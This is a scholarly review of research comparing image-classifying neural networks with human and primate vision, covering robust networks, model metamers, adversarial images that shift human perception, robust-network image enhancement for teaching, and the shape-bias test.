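McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, ran computer experiments on encoding models of human fMRI data. They fitted 14 networks and several robust ResNet-50s to four people's responses in three brain regions, which respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. For each model, they computed small image changes, or probes, that would most alter the predicted response. The standard models were far more fragile than the robust ones when the changes were kept within a budget of 5, which pilot data suggested was too small for people to notice.

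McNeal and Ratan Murty treat this fragility as a clear difference from the brain. But in the monkey recordings, IT sites respond to changes of ε = 1 that people can barely detect, so a model of the brain should perhaps be somewhat sensitive at a budget of 5 too. An fMRI measurement may be more stable than any single neuron, but McNeal and Ratan Murty acknowledge that the fMRI response to targeted patterns is unknown.

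They next applied the probes made for one model to the others. Probes from standard models had little effect on other models. To check that this was not limited to the single most sensitive direction, they took 50 voxels (measurement points) in each region and found the 50 directions in pixel space that most influenced the predicted responses. These sets of directions hardly overlapped between standard models. Since the standard models are sensitive to different directions, they can't all have the brain's sensitivities.

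Robust models overlapped more than standard ones, and their probes had more effect on other models, particularly other robust ones. But the robust models were all ResNet-50s that differed only in their training budgets, while the standard models had many different architectures, so one would expect the robust ones to have more in common anyway. Qian and colleagues' comparison with monkeys showed that even agreement between robust networks with different architectures need not mean agreement with the brain.

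McNeal and Ratan Murty made each probe by letting a model change an image as much as needed to shift its predicted response by a fixed amount. The standard models needed only changes too faint to see. The robust models needed much larger changes, and these made sense given what the brain regions do. Probes for the face region made parts of an image look more or less like a face. Probes meant to raise the response of the scene region turned people into background, while those meant to lower it blurred or erased parts of the scene. Random noise of the same size as the robust models' probes had much less effect on the other models, so size alone does not explain why the robust probes transferred.

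McNeal and Ratan Murty did not show these images to anyone in a scanner, but present them as predictions for future experiments. Such experiments are feasible. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used encoding models of human fMRI responses to make images that reliably activated the targeted regions, in both early and late visual areas and across people. A scanner study using images from matched standard and robust networks would test whether the advantage that Prince and colleagues found in monkeys extends to humans.

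## Images that a model cannot tell apart from a natural one

A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activity as a natural image at a chosen stage of a model. Metamers test whether the model and the brain are insensitive to the same image changes, while neural control experiments test whether they are sensitive to the same changes. Metamers from the late stages of standard networks mostly look like noise to people. Adversarial training makes them much easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs, and it is unclear whether making a model more robust would improve recognition further.

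### Making a metamer

Feather and colleagues start with a photograph, say of an elephant, and record its activity A at one stage of a network. They then take an image of faint grey noise and change its pixels by gradient descent, with the network's weights fixed, to reduce

$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

where A′ is the activity that the changing image produces at the same stage. The search takes 24,000 steps. The procedure is close to representation inversion, but Feather and colleagues also ran controlled recognition tests with people.

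A tiny example shows what the search does. Suppose a stage has a single unit that adds two pixel values. In the photograph, the pixels are 0.9 and 0.1, which is a sharp edge. In the noise, they are 0.52 and 0.46. Raising either pixel affects the unit equally, so gradient descent raises both by 0.01, to 0.53 and 0.47. The sum is now 1.00, as in the photograph, but there is no edge. For any linear stage, the result is

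$$x' = P\,x+(I-P)\,n$$

where x is the photograph, n is the starting noise, and P projects onto the image directions that affect the stage. The metamer copies whatever the stage registers and keeps the noise in everything it ignores. Real networks are nonlinear, so the division is less clean, but this is roughly why a metamer can look like noise even though nothing in the search pushes it to look unnatural.

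The match is never exact, so Feather and colleagues checked it in two ways. On three measures of similarity, the network's responses to the metamer and the photograph had to be closer than one would expect for two randomly chosen training images. The network also had to put both images in the same category. A close match at one stage carries over to all later stages, because their only input is that stage's output. Earlier stages can still respond quite differently to the two images.

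If the network has the same invariances as human object recognition, people should see an elephant in every metamer of the elephant photograph. When they don't, the network must be ignoring some difference that matters to people, which is called excess invariance. The metamer doesn't have to look identical to the photograph, because most of these networks only learned to name objects, and people can notice changes in colour or lighting that don't affect what the object is called. Feather and colleagues therefore asked people to recognise the metamers rather than judge whether they looked the same as the originals.

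A network that fails this test cannot be a full account of human recognition, but passing is only weak evidence that it is one. A model that copied its input would pass, because the only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself, which everyone recognises, yet the model would explain nothing about vision. The early stages of real networks pass for much the same reason, since they keep nearly all the information in the image. Passing at a late stage is stronger evidence, because by then the network has discarded much of that information.

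### What people could recognise

In the main task, people saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose among 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven, so guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. The metamers were made from 400 photographs, 25 per category, and each experiment had about 20 participants. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people classified 89% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

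Feather and colleagues tested ten standard networks, five of them trained on larger datasets than ImageNet. People easily recognised metamers from the early stages, but their accuracy fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last. Their mistakes on late-stage metamers had no reliable pattern, so they were probably not picking up even vague information, such as that the object was an animal. Two of these networks ranked first and second at the time on a benchmark for predicting the responses of primate neurons.

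Training labels don't seem to be the cause. Four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, also had late-stage metamers that people recognised at close to chance. One was a version of Momentum Contrast, the method that improved predictions for V4. These networks are trained to ignore certain changes, such as cropping, but apparently they also acquire many invariances that the training didn't target.

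Reliance on texture doesn't explain the failure either. Standard networks tend to classify objects by texture more than people do. Training them on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs with altered textures, makes them rely more on shape. Feather and colleagues made metamers from a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained this way, but people found them no easier to recognise than metamers from the standard versions.

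For all five adversarially trained networks that Feather and colleagues first tested, people recognised the metamers significantly better than those of the standard network with the same architecture. As a control, the researchers trained other networks on images with random changes of the same size, which did not bring the same benefit. So the improvement doesn't come just from training on slightly altered images. The control is less informative about randomised smoothing, which usually involves much stronger noise and should also help, according to the off-manifold account.

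Fine noise hiding the object explains at most part of why people struggle to recognise a standard network's metamers. Robust networks tend to prefer coarser detail, so Feather and colleagues tested the effect of fine noise by making smoother metamers from a standard AlexNet. They added a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels and another that kept pixel values in the normal range. People recognised these metamers better than the original ones, but less well than those of the adversarially trained AlexNet, and far less well than photographs. The penalties also made it harder to match the network's activity. With the strongest smoothing at the earliest stage, only 2 of 400 metamers passed the checks, so the researchers used weaker smoothing there.

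The robust networks' late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and the 16-way task probably understates the gap. A brown blur on a green background may be enough for someone to choose "bear" over "keyboard" or "oven" without really seeing a bear.

The pattern was similar in hearing. Feather and colleagues used two word-recognition networks to make metamers of speech, then asked people to identify the middle word from 793 options. Adversarial training usually made the words easier to identify, and it helped more when it altered a simulation of the ear's output than when it altered the raw sound wave.

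### Robustness and recognisability come apart

Feather and colleagues tested whether more robust networks have more recognisable metamers, as they should if robustness itself makes metamers recognisable. Across 26 visual networks, robustness correlated at 0.73 with people's recognition of final-stage metamers, but most of that correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and all the others. Among 25 adversarially trained networks from a public robustness benchmark, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant, although the networks varied considerably on both measures.

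Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but that robustness itself is not the cause. The correlations alone don't quite establish the second claim. With 25 networks, a rough 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship between robustness and recognisability is still possible. The networks also differed in architecture and training method, which could hide an effect of robustness.

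A comparison of two altered versions of AlexNet is more direct. Like many networks, AlexNet shrinks its internal maps by keeping only some of the values, which can turn fine patterns into false coarse ones, an error called aliasing. If a row of stripes has the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the network keeps every second value, the result is 1, 1, 1, the same as for a solid white row. If the stripes shift by one pixel, the result is 0, 0, 0, the same as for a black row. LowpassAlexNet blurs the maps before shrinking them, so the stripes become a uniform grey, much as they would for a person standing too far away to see them. The other version, VOneAlexNet, starts with fixed filters modelled on V1, with noise added to their output during training.

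The two versions were about equally robust to adversarial attacks, and both were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet. But people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much better, mostly at intermediate stages, with little improvement at the final ones. Two networks can thus resist attacks on their final answer about equally well while discarding very different information at intermediate stages. An ordinary engineering fix can also remove some excess invariance without adversarial training.

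Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, found a similar split between two adversarially trained networks. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG16, an older design without shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 1. The two had similar accuracy under attack, 51% and 48%. People then judged whether each network's metamers looked more like the original photograph or the noise the search started from. They chose the photograph 96% of the time for the ResNet-18 and 39% of the time for the VGG16. On ImageNet, however, people chose the photograph for 96% of a robust VGG16's metamers, so the architecture alone doesn't cause the problem.

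How well people recognised a network's metamers also had little relation to how well the network predicted neural responses. For each of V1, V2, V4 and IT, Feather and colleagues took the stage of each network that best predicted that area on Brain-Score, and compared its score with people's recognition of metamers from that stage. None of the four correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. Given the noise in the data, the highest correlation they could have measured for IT was about 0.92. However, the networks' Brain-Score results were fairly similar, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

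This is less surprising because few pairs of photographs differ only in ways that a network ignores, and the metamer search is designed to find such pairs. The neural control experiments also revealed differences between networks that tests with photographs had not.

Encoding models fitted to the same brain can also have different invariances. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) fitted 80 networks from 15 architecture families to fMRI responses from V1 and V4 in eight people. They then made images that preserved the brain responses that every network in one family predicted. On a scale where 1 is the average squared difference between the responses predicted for two photographs, the error was 0.09 within the family and 0.41 in other families. The error within a family was low because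 the search aimed for that. But an image that leaves one family's predictions almost unchanged often changes another's substantially, so at most one of the two families can be predicting the brain's response to it correctly. Ono and colleagues did not show the images to people, so they could not determine which families are closer to human vision.

### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from its robust versions. Across 219 stages of the various networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised.

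Feather and colleagues infer that standard networks have many *idiosyncratic invariances*, which neither people nor other networks share, and that adversarial training removes some of them. They argue against the alternative that it adds invariances peculiar to the robust network, because that would have made the network's metamers harder for other networks to recognise.

The correlation between people and networks is strong partly because the 219 stages include many early ones whose metamers everyone recognises, since they are almost copies of the photographs. The comparison between standard and robust ResNet-50s is better evidence because it uses the same stages of the same architecture. People also recognised the robust networks' metamers better, so the result can't be explained entirely by peculiarities that robust networks share with one another, such as those they seemed to share when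 Qian and colleagues compared them with monkeys.

If the problem is peculiar to each network, matching several networks at once should reduce it, because the image can no longer differ from the natural one in ways that only one network is insensitive to. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with groups of three or four networks. Their search takes ten steps to match each network in turn, for 40,000 steps in total. They scored the resulting images by how often about 25 other networks gave them the expected label.

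| Networks matched together | Appearance of late-stage metamers | Recognition by other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional | object visible under some noise | high |
| Robust convolutional | clear, with a checkerboard pattern | high |
| Standard transformers | unnatural | low |
| Robust transformers | natural | low |

The most informative result came from the standard convolutional networks, which together produced recognisable images without any adversarial training, although each alone would probably have produced noise. This supports the view that much of the excess invariance is specific to individual networks. The result doesn't extend to standard transformers, which may share more invariances that other networks lack.

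The metamers of robust transformers looked like natural images, yet other networks often failed to label them correctly. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers preserve the overall look of an image but lose the fine details that convolutional networks need. They also point out that small changes can make a network misclassify an image that people still recognise easily. They judged the metamers' appearance by eye and with automatic image-quality measures, but did not test whether people could recognise them. The low scores may therefore reflect weaknesses in the networks that labelled the metamers, and people might recognise these images perfectly well.

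### Whether people have such invariances too

As with adversarial examples, the comparison between people and networks is not entirely fair, because nobody can run the same search on a person's brain. Each person may also have idiosyncratic invariances, so a metamer made for one person's visual system might look like noise to someone else. If so, such invariances would be a normal feature of recognition systems and would not separate networks from people.

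Feather and colleagues raise this possibility but argue against it, because adversarial training and reduced aliasing both made networks less idiosyncratic. These results show that a recognition system doesn't have to be as idiosyncratic as a standard network. People could therefore lack such invariances, but the results don't show that they do, and even the improved networks still had plenty of them.

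Reznik and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. On their synthetic images, people agreed with one another more often than 17 robust classifiers agreed with people, even though the researchers had designed the images against other networks. The classifiers would therefore be very unusual if treated as additional people. But the researchers had not designed the images against any individual person either, and they accept that images designed against one person might exist.

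*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes judging the difference between a model and a brain against the difference between one brain and another. For metamers, this standard would mean comparing how well people recognise a network's metamers with how well they recognise another person's metamers, which no one can make yet.

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) let people's answers guide the search. They used a robust ResNet-50 only to choose which ways to change a photograph. At an early, a middle and a late layer, they measured how strongly pairs of filters respond together across the image, and picked three independent patterns of variation in these measurements. On each trial, a participant saw the original and a changed version, then one of the two again, and had to say which one it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller and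 one mistake made it larger, so the changes settled near the size that each person could detect about 71% of the time.

The eight participants were least sensitive to changes in the early layer's statistics. By four measures of image difference, the image had to change more before they noticed. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the robust network matches people less well at its early layer than at its later ones. This is compatible with the finding that early-stage metamers are the easiest to recognise, because the two experiments concern opposite errors. Kamao and colleagues looked for differences that a network responds to but people miss, whereas Feather and colleagues looked for differences that people see but a network discards, and an early stage discards very little.

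The thresholds also differed between people, typically by 13% to 20% of the average for images shown near the centre of vision. This variation is modest, and some of it must be measurement noise. But every participant was tested along the same few directions, all taken from a network, so the tests could easily have missed an invariance specific to one person.

A more basic doubt is whether the brain discards information the way these networks do. Feather and colleagues suggest that it might keep an object's identity and pose as separate, readable quantities. A person could then recognise a dog from any angle even if no stage of visual processing represented all views of the dog identically. If so, a network trained only to name objects may always have late-stage metamers that people don't recognise, and training it on several tasks might help more than making it robust.

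### How the search affects the result

Any photograph has an enormous number of metamers at a given stage of a network, and each search finds only a few of them. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample these metamers evenly. Uneven sampling could make one network look better than another, but the unrecognisable metamers would still exist.

Nanda and colleagues tested how much the search matters by adding a term to what it minimises:

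$$\frac{\|g(x_t)-g(x)\|}{\|g(x_t)\|}+\lambda R(x)$$

In this formula, g is the network's activity at the chosen layer, x_t is the photograph, x is the image being changed, and λ sets the weight of the extra term R. Feather and colleagues used this search with R = 0. A "human-leaning" R favours smooth, natural-looking images, as many published visualisations of networks do. An "adversarial" R favours images that look as different as possible from the photograph, as measured by LPIPS. The table gives the percentage of resulting images that were closer to the photograph than to the starting noise by the same measure.

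| ImageNet network | No extra term | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-18 | 42 | 47 | 0 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 51 | 46 | 14 |
| Robust VGG16 | 56 | 56 | 11 |
| Standard ResNet-18 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Standard VGG16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human-leaning term makes two of the standard networks look better than they are, which may be why some earlier studies found human-like features in the late layers of standard networks while others did not. The adversarial term almost eliminates the robust networks' advantage. An unconstrained search therefore typically finds recognisable metamers for a robust network, but the network also has metamers that look nothing like the photograph.

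The near-zero figures call for some caution, because LPIPS was used both to guide the search and to score the results. Some of the images may have fooled LPIPS more than they would fool a person, and Nanda and colleagues did not survey people about them. LPIPS also differed from people on the images made without an extra term. It rated 54% of the robust ResNet-50's images as closer to the photograph, while people chose the photograph for 99.5% of them. People chose it for 5% of the standard ResNet-50's images. They could also match 97% of the robust network's images to the right photograph out of three similar ones, which requires more than a vague resemblance.

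In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a single output unit active, such as the one for "cup", while making the image as different as possible from the original at some earlier stage of the model. A generative network kept the images fairly natural. In one test on a robust ResNet-50, the final images were at an ℓ2 distance of about 271 from the original, roughly twice the typical distance between two photographs, while the unit's response fell by about a third.

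Twenty-five people then sorted such images into 12 categories. They recognised the robust network's images better than the standard network's, and this advantage was largest when the search had maximised the difference from the original image in pixels. When the search maximised the difference at a deep layer instead, the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier, so the gap narrowed.

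Tausani and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget does not make a network's more abstract invariances easier for people to interpret. The decline may also partly reflect how human-like the deep layers are. If distances in a robust network's deep layers correspond to differences that people see, then pushing an image far away in such a layer *should* make it look less like the original object, though the "cup" unit's response to it would still be an error. This explanation seems to imply the same decline after training with an ℓ∞ budget, which Tausani and colleagues did not find, but only other robust networks judged the images in that case.

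## Small image changes that alter what people see

Experiments have shown that people are only partly immune to adversarial changes. Many researchers had concluded that people were immune, since adversarial examples seemed to expose differences that a network detects and people don't, the reverse of metamers. Changes designed with standard networks slightly bias people's choices, and changes designed with robust networks can make most people name a different animal. It is less clear whether those people are mistaken.

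### Slight biases from standard networks

An image that fools several networks often fools another that wasn't used to design it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such images also fool people. They designed each change to work against ten standard ImageNet networks at once, after giving each network an extra layer that blurs the outer parts of the image, much as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, which is easy to see.

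Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and chose between two options, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the adversarial pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the object, and it had almost no effect on networks. People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the controls. In a later analysis of the same experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points.

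Elsayed and colleagues included trials in which both options were wrong, to test whether the correctly aligned pattern had just hidden the parts of the animal that people needed to see. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the targeted animal more than half the time, so the pattern carried some information about that category. The bias was clear in their faster responses but not significant in the slowest third.

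*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and gave people unlimited time to look. In one experiment, about 390 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, both versions still looked like an omelette, but the researchers had altered one towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the version that looked more like a truck. Always preferring the sharper or less distorted version could not produce the right answer to both questions.

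With changes of only 2 levels, people chose in the adversarial direction on 52% of trials, and a network not used to make the images did so on 85.3%. If the change decides people's answers on a share p of trials and they guess on the rest, then 50% + p/2 = 52%, so p is 4%. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network.

The images came from six highly accurate ImageNet networks, apparently trained in the ordinary way. Standard networks therefore share some sensitivities with people, but these account for little of what changes the networks' answers. The effect on people is reliable across hundreds of participants and grows with the size of the change. Yet people made few errors when they just had to name the object, even with changes of 16 levels.

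Using several networks at once probably helped, as it did with metamers. When Elsayed and colleagues altered a picture of a cat so that networks would classify it as a dog, it looked less like a dog if they used fewer networks.

The type of network used to alter the images also affected people's choices. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of images altered towards the same category, one by convolutional networks and one by transformers with similar accuracy, and people more often chose the transformers' image as the better example of the category. The transformers' changes contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the image whose changes had stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. Robust networks also typically have input gradients that follow edges, so they might have a larger effect on people.

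### Large effects from robust networks

Gaziv and colleagues tested this with four ResNet-50s that differed only in training budget, which was 0 (a standard network), 1, 3 or 10 in ℓ2 norm. They used PGD to change each photograph in two ways. A disruption change raises the network's loss on the correct category, whatever answer it gives instead. A targeted change lowers the loss on a chosen wrong category. The test budgets ran from 0.1 to 50.

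The 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no noise pattern afterwards, and then pressed one of nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The researchers corrected the scores for occasional random answers, estimating how often these occurred from trials with a plain circle or triangle.

| Image change with an ℓ2 size of up to 30 | Effect on people's answers |
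|---|---|
| Random noise | 13.4% wrong, compared with 11.6% on unaltered photographs |
| Disruption by the standard network | almost none |
| Disruption by the robust network (training budget 3) | about 90% no longer named the original animal |
| Blend with a photograph of the target animal | target chosen no more often than for unaltered photographs |
| Targeted change by the robust network (training budget 3) | target chosen about 60% of the time (chance is 11%) |

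The figures for random noise come from the supplement to the published version of the paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

The lack of effect from the standard network doesn't contradict the slight bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found. Their task was designed to detect weak influences. People chose between two versions of the same photograph, so the original object could not help them decide. In Gaziv and colleagues' task, a faint hint of "cat" competes with a clearly visible dog.

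The training budget affected the results roughly as the theory predicted. Changes made with the network trained at a budget of 1 had less effect on people. The network trained at 10 was about as good as the one trained at 3 for targeted changes, but it needed somewhat larger changes to disrupt people's answers. Networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget were significantly weaker at targeted changes. This is a reason to be cautious about the robust networks on public leaderboards, which have usually been trained with ℓ∞ budgets.

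Gaziv and colleagues also tested each image on a second robust network with the same design and training as the first but different random starting weights. This allowed a fair comparison with people because the second network, like people, was not used directly to design the images. People needed changes about twice as large as the second network did for the same share of their answers to be disrupted.

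This factor of two may overstate how stable human vision is. The second network has the same architecture and training data as the one used to design the changes, so it probably shares many of its peculiar weaknesses. Smaller changes designed with a model closer to human vision might affect people just as much, so Gaziv and colleagues treat their results as a lower limit on human sensitivity.

The targeted changes also worked on other starting images. People chose the target 51% of the time when the researchers started with pictures of the same animals from another source, and 55% of the time with arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. Starting from pure noise gave the highest rate, 70%, even though some of the resulting images were not convincing pictures of the target. Noise contains no competing object, and people had to press one of the nine buttons, so a vague resemblance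 may have been enough. To some extent this also applies to the photographs, since someone who sees a dog with a strange beak may choose "bird" without thinking that the picture shows a normal bird.

Gaziv and colleagues also altered photographs towards two categories at once, such as frog and bird, to split people's answers equally between them, but this only partly worked. The search usually combined features of the two animals instead of drawing them side by side, which suggests that it wasn't just adding a small picture of each in a spare corner.

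### Has the picture simply changed?

People can see a change of 30, or about 20 brightness levels per value. If the search replaces a dog's face with a bird's head, "bird" is a reasonable description of the new picture. On this view, neither the person nor the network is mistaken in calling it a bird.

The budget is large enough to allow changes that alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch, which changed the photograph by only 19, and replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry, which changed another by 22. They also cite a case in which a pattern of 16 brightness levels made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is an ImageNet category.

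Gaziv and colleagues note that a change of 30 is small compared with the typical distance between two photographs, which is about 130. For comparison, they also tested blending, which moves every pixel value part of the way towards a photograph of the target animal. Blending had no effect on people's answers at this budget, so a change of 30 does not automatically make the target visible.

Neither point is as strong as it looks. At a budget of 30, blending goes only 30/130, or 23%, of the way to the other photograph, which leaves a faint ghost of the target over a clear picture of the original. The budget goes much further if the change is confined to one area. Squared distances add up over pixels, so replacing a share s of the image with part of an unrelated photograph costs about 130√s. Setting this equal to 30 gives

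$$s=\left(\frac{30}{130}\right)^2\approx 0.053$$

or a square of roughly 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are only 32 by 32 pixels, and people can recognise the objects in them. A small pasted picture would therefore be a harder baseline to beat than a blend.

But pasting probably doesn't explain the whole effect. A pasted 50-pixel bird would leave most of a large dog visible, and many people would presumably still answer "dog". The robust network's changes kept people from naming the original animal in about 90% of answers, so they probably reuse and reshape what is already in the photograph.

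According to the supplement, disruption rates at a test budget of 20 were about the same whether people saw the images for 100 or 800 milliseconds. But in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, people with unlimited time generally saw the original object. If the picture really had changed, we would expect the effect to survive a longer look, but many visual illusions also survive one, so the result doesn't settle whether the picture really changed.

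Bartoldson and colleagues saw a similar effect in the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled their most robust network. They judged 727 of these images invalid because too few of the labellers (three team members and GPT-4) could identify the original object with any confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues say that these images clearly depict the wrong object and should not count against a network, whereas Gaziv and colleagues describe such sensitivity as a "bug" in human vision.

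The disagreement is partly about what counts as an error. Elsayed and colleagues called an answer wrong if it differed from people's label for the original photograph, because they assumed their changes were too small to alter the true category. That assumption is in dispute at a test budget of 30. An altered photograph no longer records a real animal, so there is no independent fact to check the answer against.

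### What shared sensitivity would mean

The objection about painting in the target doesn't refute the claim that robust networks and people share sensitivities, because they can share them whether or not either is right. But the objection does change how significant the claim is.

Suppose first that people's answers are errors. Then ordinary photographs lie close to images that people misperceive, and researchers can use a robust ResNet-50 to find many such images. Human vision would share some of the instability that remains in robust networks. Training networks to resist changes of this size could then make them less like people.

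If people's answers are correct, the experiment shows that the robust network has learned enough about how birds look to people to turn a dog into one with small changes. It reveals little about the weaknesses of human vision. The result still distinguishes the robust network from a standard one, whose changes had no such effect at the same size limit. But it is weaker evidence for the robust network as a model of vision, because a system can be good at drawing birds without recognising them as people do. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on monkey face cells, a generative network with no information about neurons did about as well as an encoding model.

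On either reading, success shows only that people share some of the network's sensitivities. Reznik and colleagues note that this partial match can let images transfer from a network to people even if the two have different category boundaries. A targeted search continues until the network is confident of the new category or the budget runs out, so the final image may be far past the point where the network's answer changed. People could place the boundary somewhere quite different and still agree with the network about the final image.

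Veerabadran and colleagues found a slight effect with changes of 2 brightness levels, but they used standard networks. Repeating their side-by-side task with robust networks would give a cleaner test of how much sensitivity people share with these networks, because changes this small can hardly depict an object. Some effect is plausible, since changes too faint for people to detect alter responses in monkey IT when they are designed using a robust network.

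### Images that divide people

Gaziv and colleagues pooled answers from many people, so they could not tell which effects were common to everyone. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for images that people disagree about. They mostly used handwritten digits and did not choose their classifiers for robustness. In one method, a diffusion model generated each image while one classifier guided it towards, say, "3" and another towards "7". In a second method, they aimed for images that a single classifier rated as equally likely to be either digit.

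After exclusions, 246 people gave 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. The classifiers were therefore good at producing images between a 3 and a 7, though people often agreed on which of the two they saw.

The networks' uncertainty poorly predicted which images people would disagree about. For VGG, a standard convolutional network, its correlation with the spread of people's answers was 0.08. After further training on those answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. Adding training on one person's answers improved predictions of that person's choices by about another 5 percentage points. Wei and colleagues then used pairs of these personalised networks to make images meant to get different answers from two particular people, and succeeded more often than a random baseline.

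The objection about painting in the target is weaker here, because when two people read the same image differently, their answers can't both reflect an unambiguous new digit. But most of the information about individual people came from their own answers, and ordinary training on digits had not given the networks human-like uncertainty.

### Helping people learn categories

Adding a category's features to an image may be a flaw in an experiment on human error, but it could be useful for teaching. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used robust ResNet-50s to strengthen the features of an image's *correct* category, so that novices could learn what to look for.

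They first tested this on photographs of familiar animals, which people saw for 17 milliseconds and sorted into 16 categories. Changes that raised the network's score for the correct animal increased people's accuracy from 75% to 84% at a test budget of 20. Three ordinary image-enhancement methods, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, had no significant effect, although they changed the images more on average. The network's score for the correct category in an unaltered photograph also predicted how often people would categorize it correctly, and was a better predictor than earlier measures of image difficulty.

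L-WISE uses the score in both ways. Participants learned to tell apart four moth species, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign and precancerous colon tissue. Chance accuracy is 25% in the first two tasks and 50% in the third. Most experiments used made-up category names so that nobody could guess the answer from the name. Participants trained on eight blocks of 16 images, seeing the correct answer after each response, and then took a test without feedback on 40 new, unaltered images.

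In the first block, L-WISE showed only images from the easiest 10% of each category and enhanced them with an ℓ2 budget of 8. Each later block added harder images and halved the budget, to 4, then 2, and so on. The last two blocks used unaltered images of any difficulty. A control group saw randomly chosen, unaltered images throughout. Other groups received only the enhancement or only the selection by difficulty, sometimes in shuffled order instead of from easy to hard.

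| Training images | Test accuracy, moths | Test accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered (control) | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, strongest first | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Selected, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Selected, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Both methods (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

Talbot and colleagues report that the margin of accuracy above chance rose by 33% to 72% across the three tasks. For moths, the margin rose from 22 to 35 percentage points, so a 13-point rise in accuracy counts as a gain of nearly 60%. People in the L-WISE groups also finished the same number of training trials 20% to 23% faster.

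The combination was not significantly more accurate than the better single methods. Enhancement worked best when it started strong and faded. Selection worked at least as well in shuffled order, so people may have benefited simply from seeing easier examples. Choosing good photographs with a robust network was thus about as effective as altering them.

In one moth species, the enhancement enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. The test images were unaltered, so the people who trained on enhanced images must have learned something that also applies to real moths. This makes the result better evidence of useful shared features than a forced choice about an altered picture. However, no group in the table trained on images enhanced by a standard network, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on robustness.

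Enhancement can also hide variation that learners need to see. When large image changes were allowed, benign moles all began to look like smooth, uniform blobs, which exaggerated a real difference from melanoma. The skin images came mostly from people with pale skin, and melanoma often looks different on darker skin. Talbot and colleagues warn that the method could pass this bias on to medical trainees.

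## Shape bias, error patterns and similarity judgements

Researchers can also compare networks with people on images made without using a model, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. Robust networks rely on shape much more than standard networks, and in this respect are more like people. But there is little evidence that they make the same mistakes as people. Blurring a standard network's input images also seems to increase its reliance on shape about as much as adversarial training does.

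### The cue-conflict test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced a test in which an image's shape and texture belong to different categories. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, for example. The images come from style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the textures of another. People and networks sort them into 16 categories. For this image, "cat" counts as a shape choice and "elephant" as a texture choice. The shape bias is

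$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two N's are the numbers of shape choices and texture choices. The full set has 1,280 images, but in 80 of them the shape and texture match, which leaves 1,200. People have a shape bias of about 0.96 and a standard ResNet-50 has one of about 0.22.

The formula excludes answers that match neither cue. Suppose one network follows shape on 750 images and texture on 250, and gives some other answer on the remaining 200. A second network follows shape on 75 images and texture on 25, and answers "oven" on the other 1,100. Both have a shape bias of 0.75, although the second matches either cue on only 100 of the 1,200 images.

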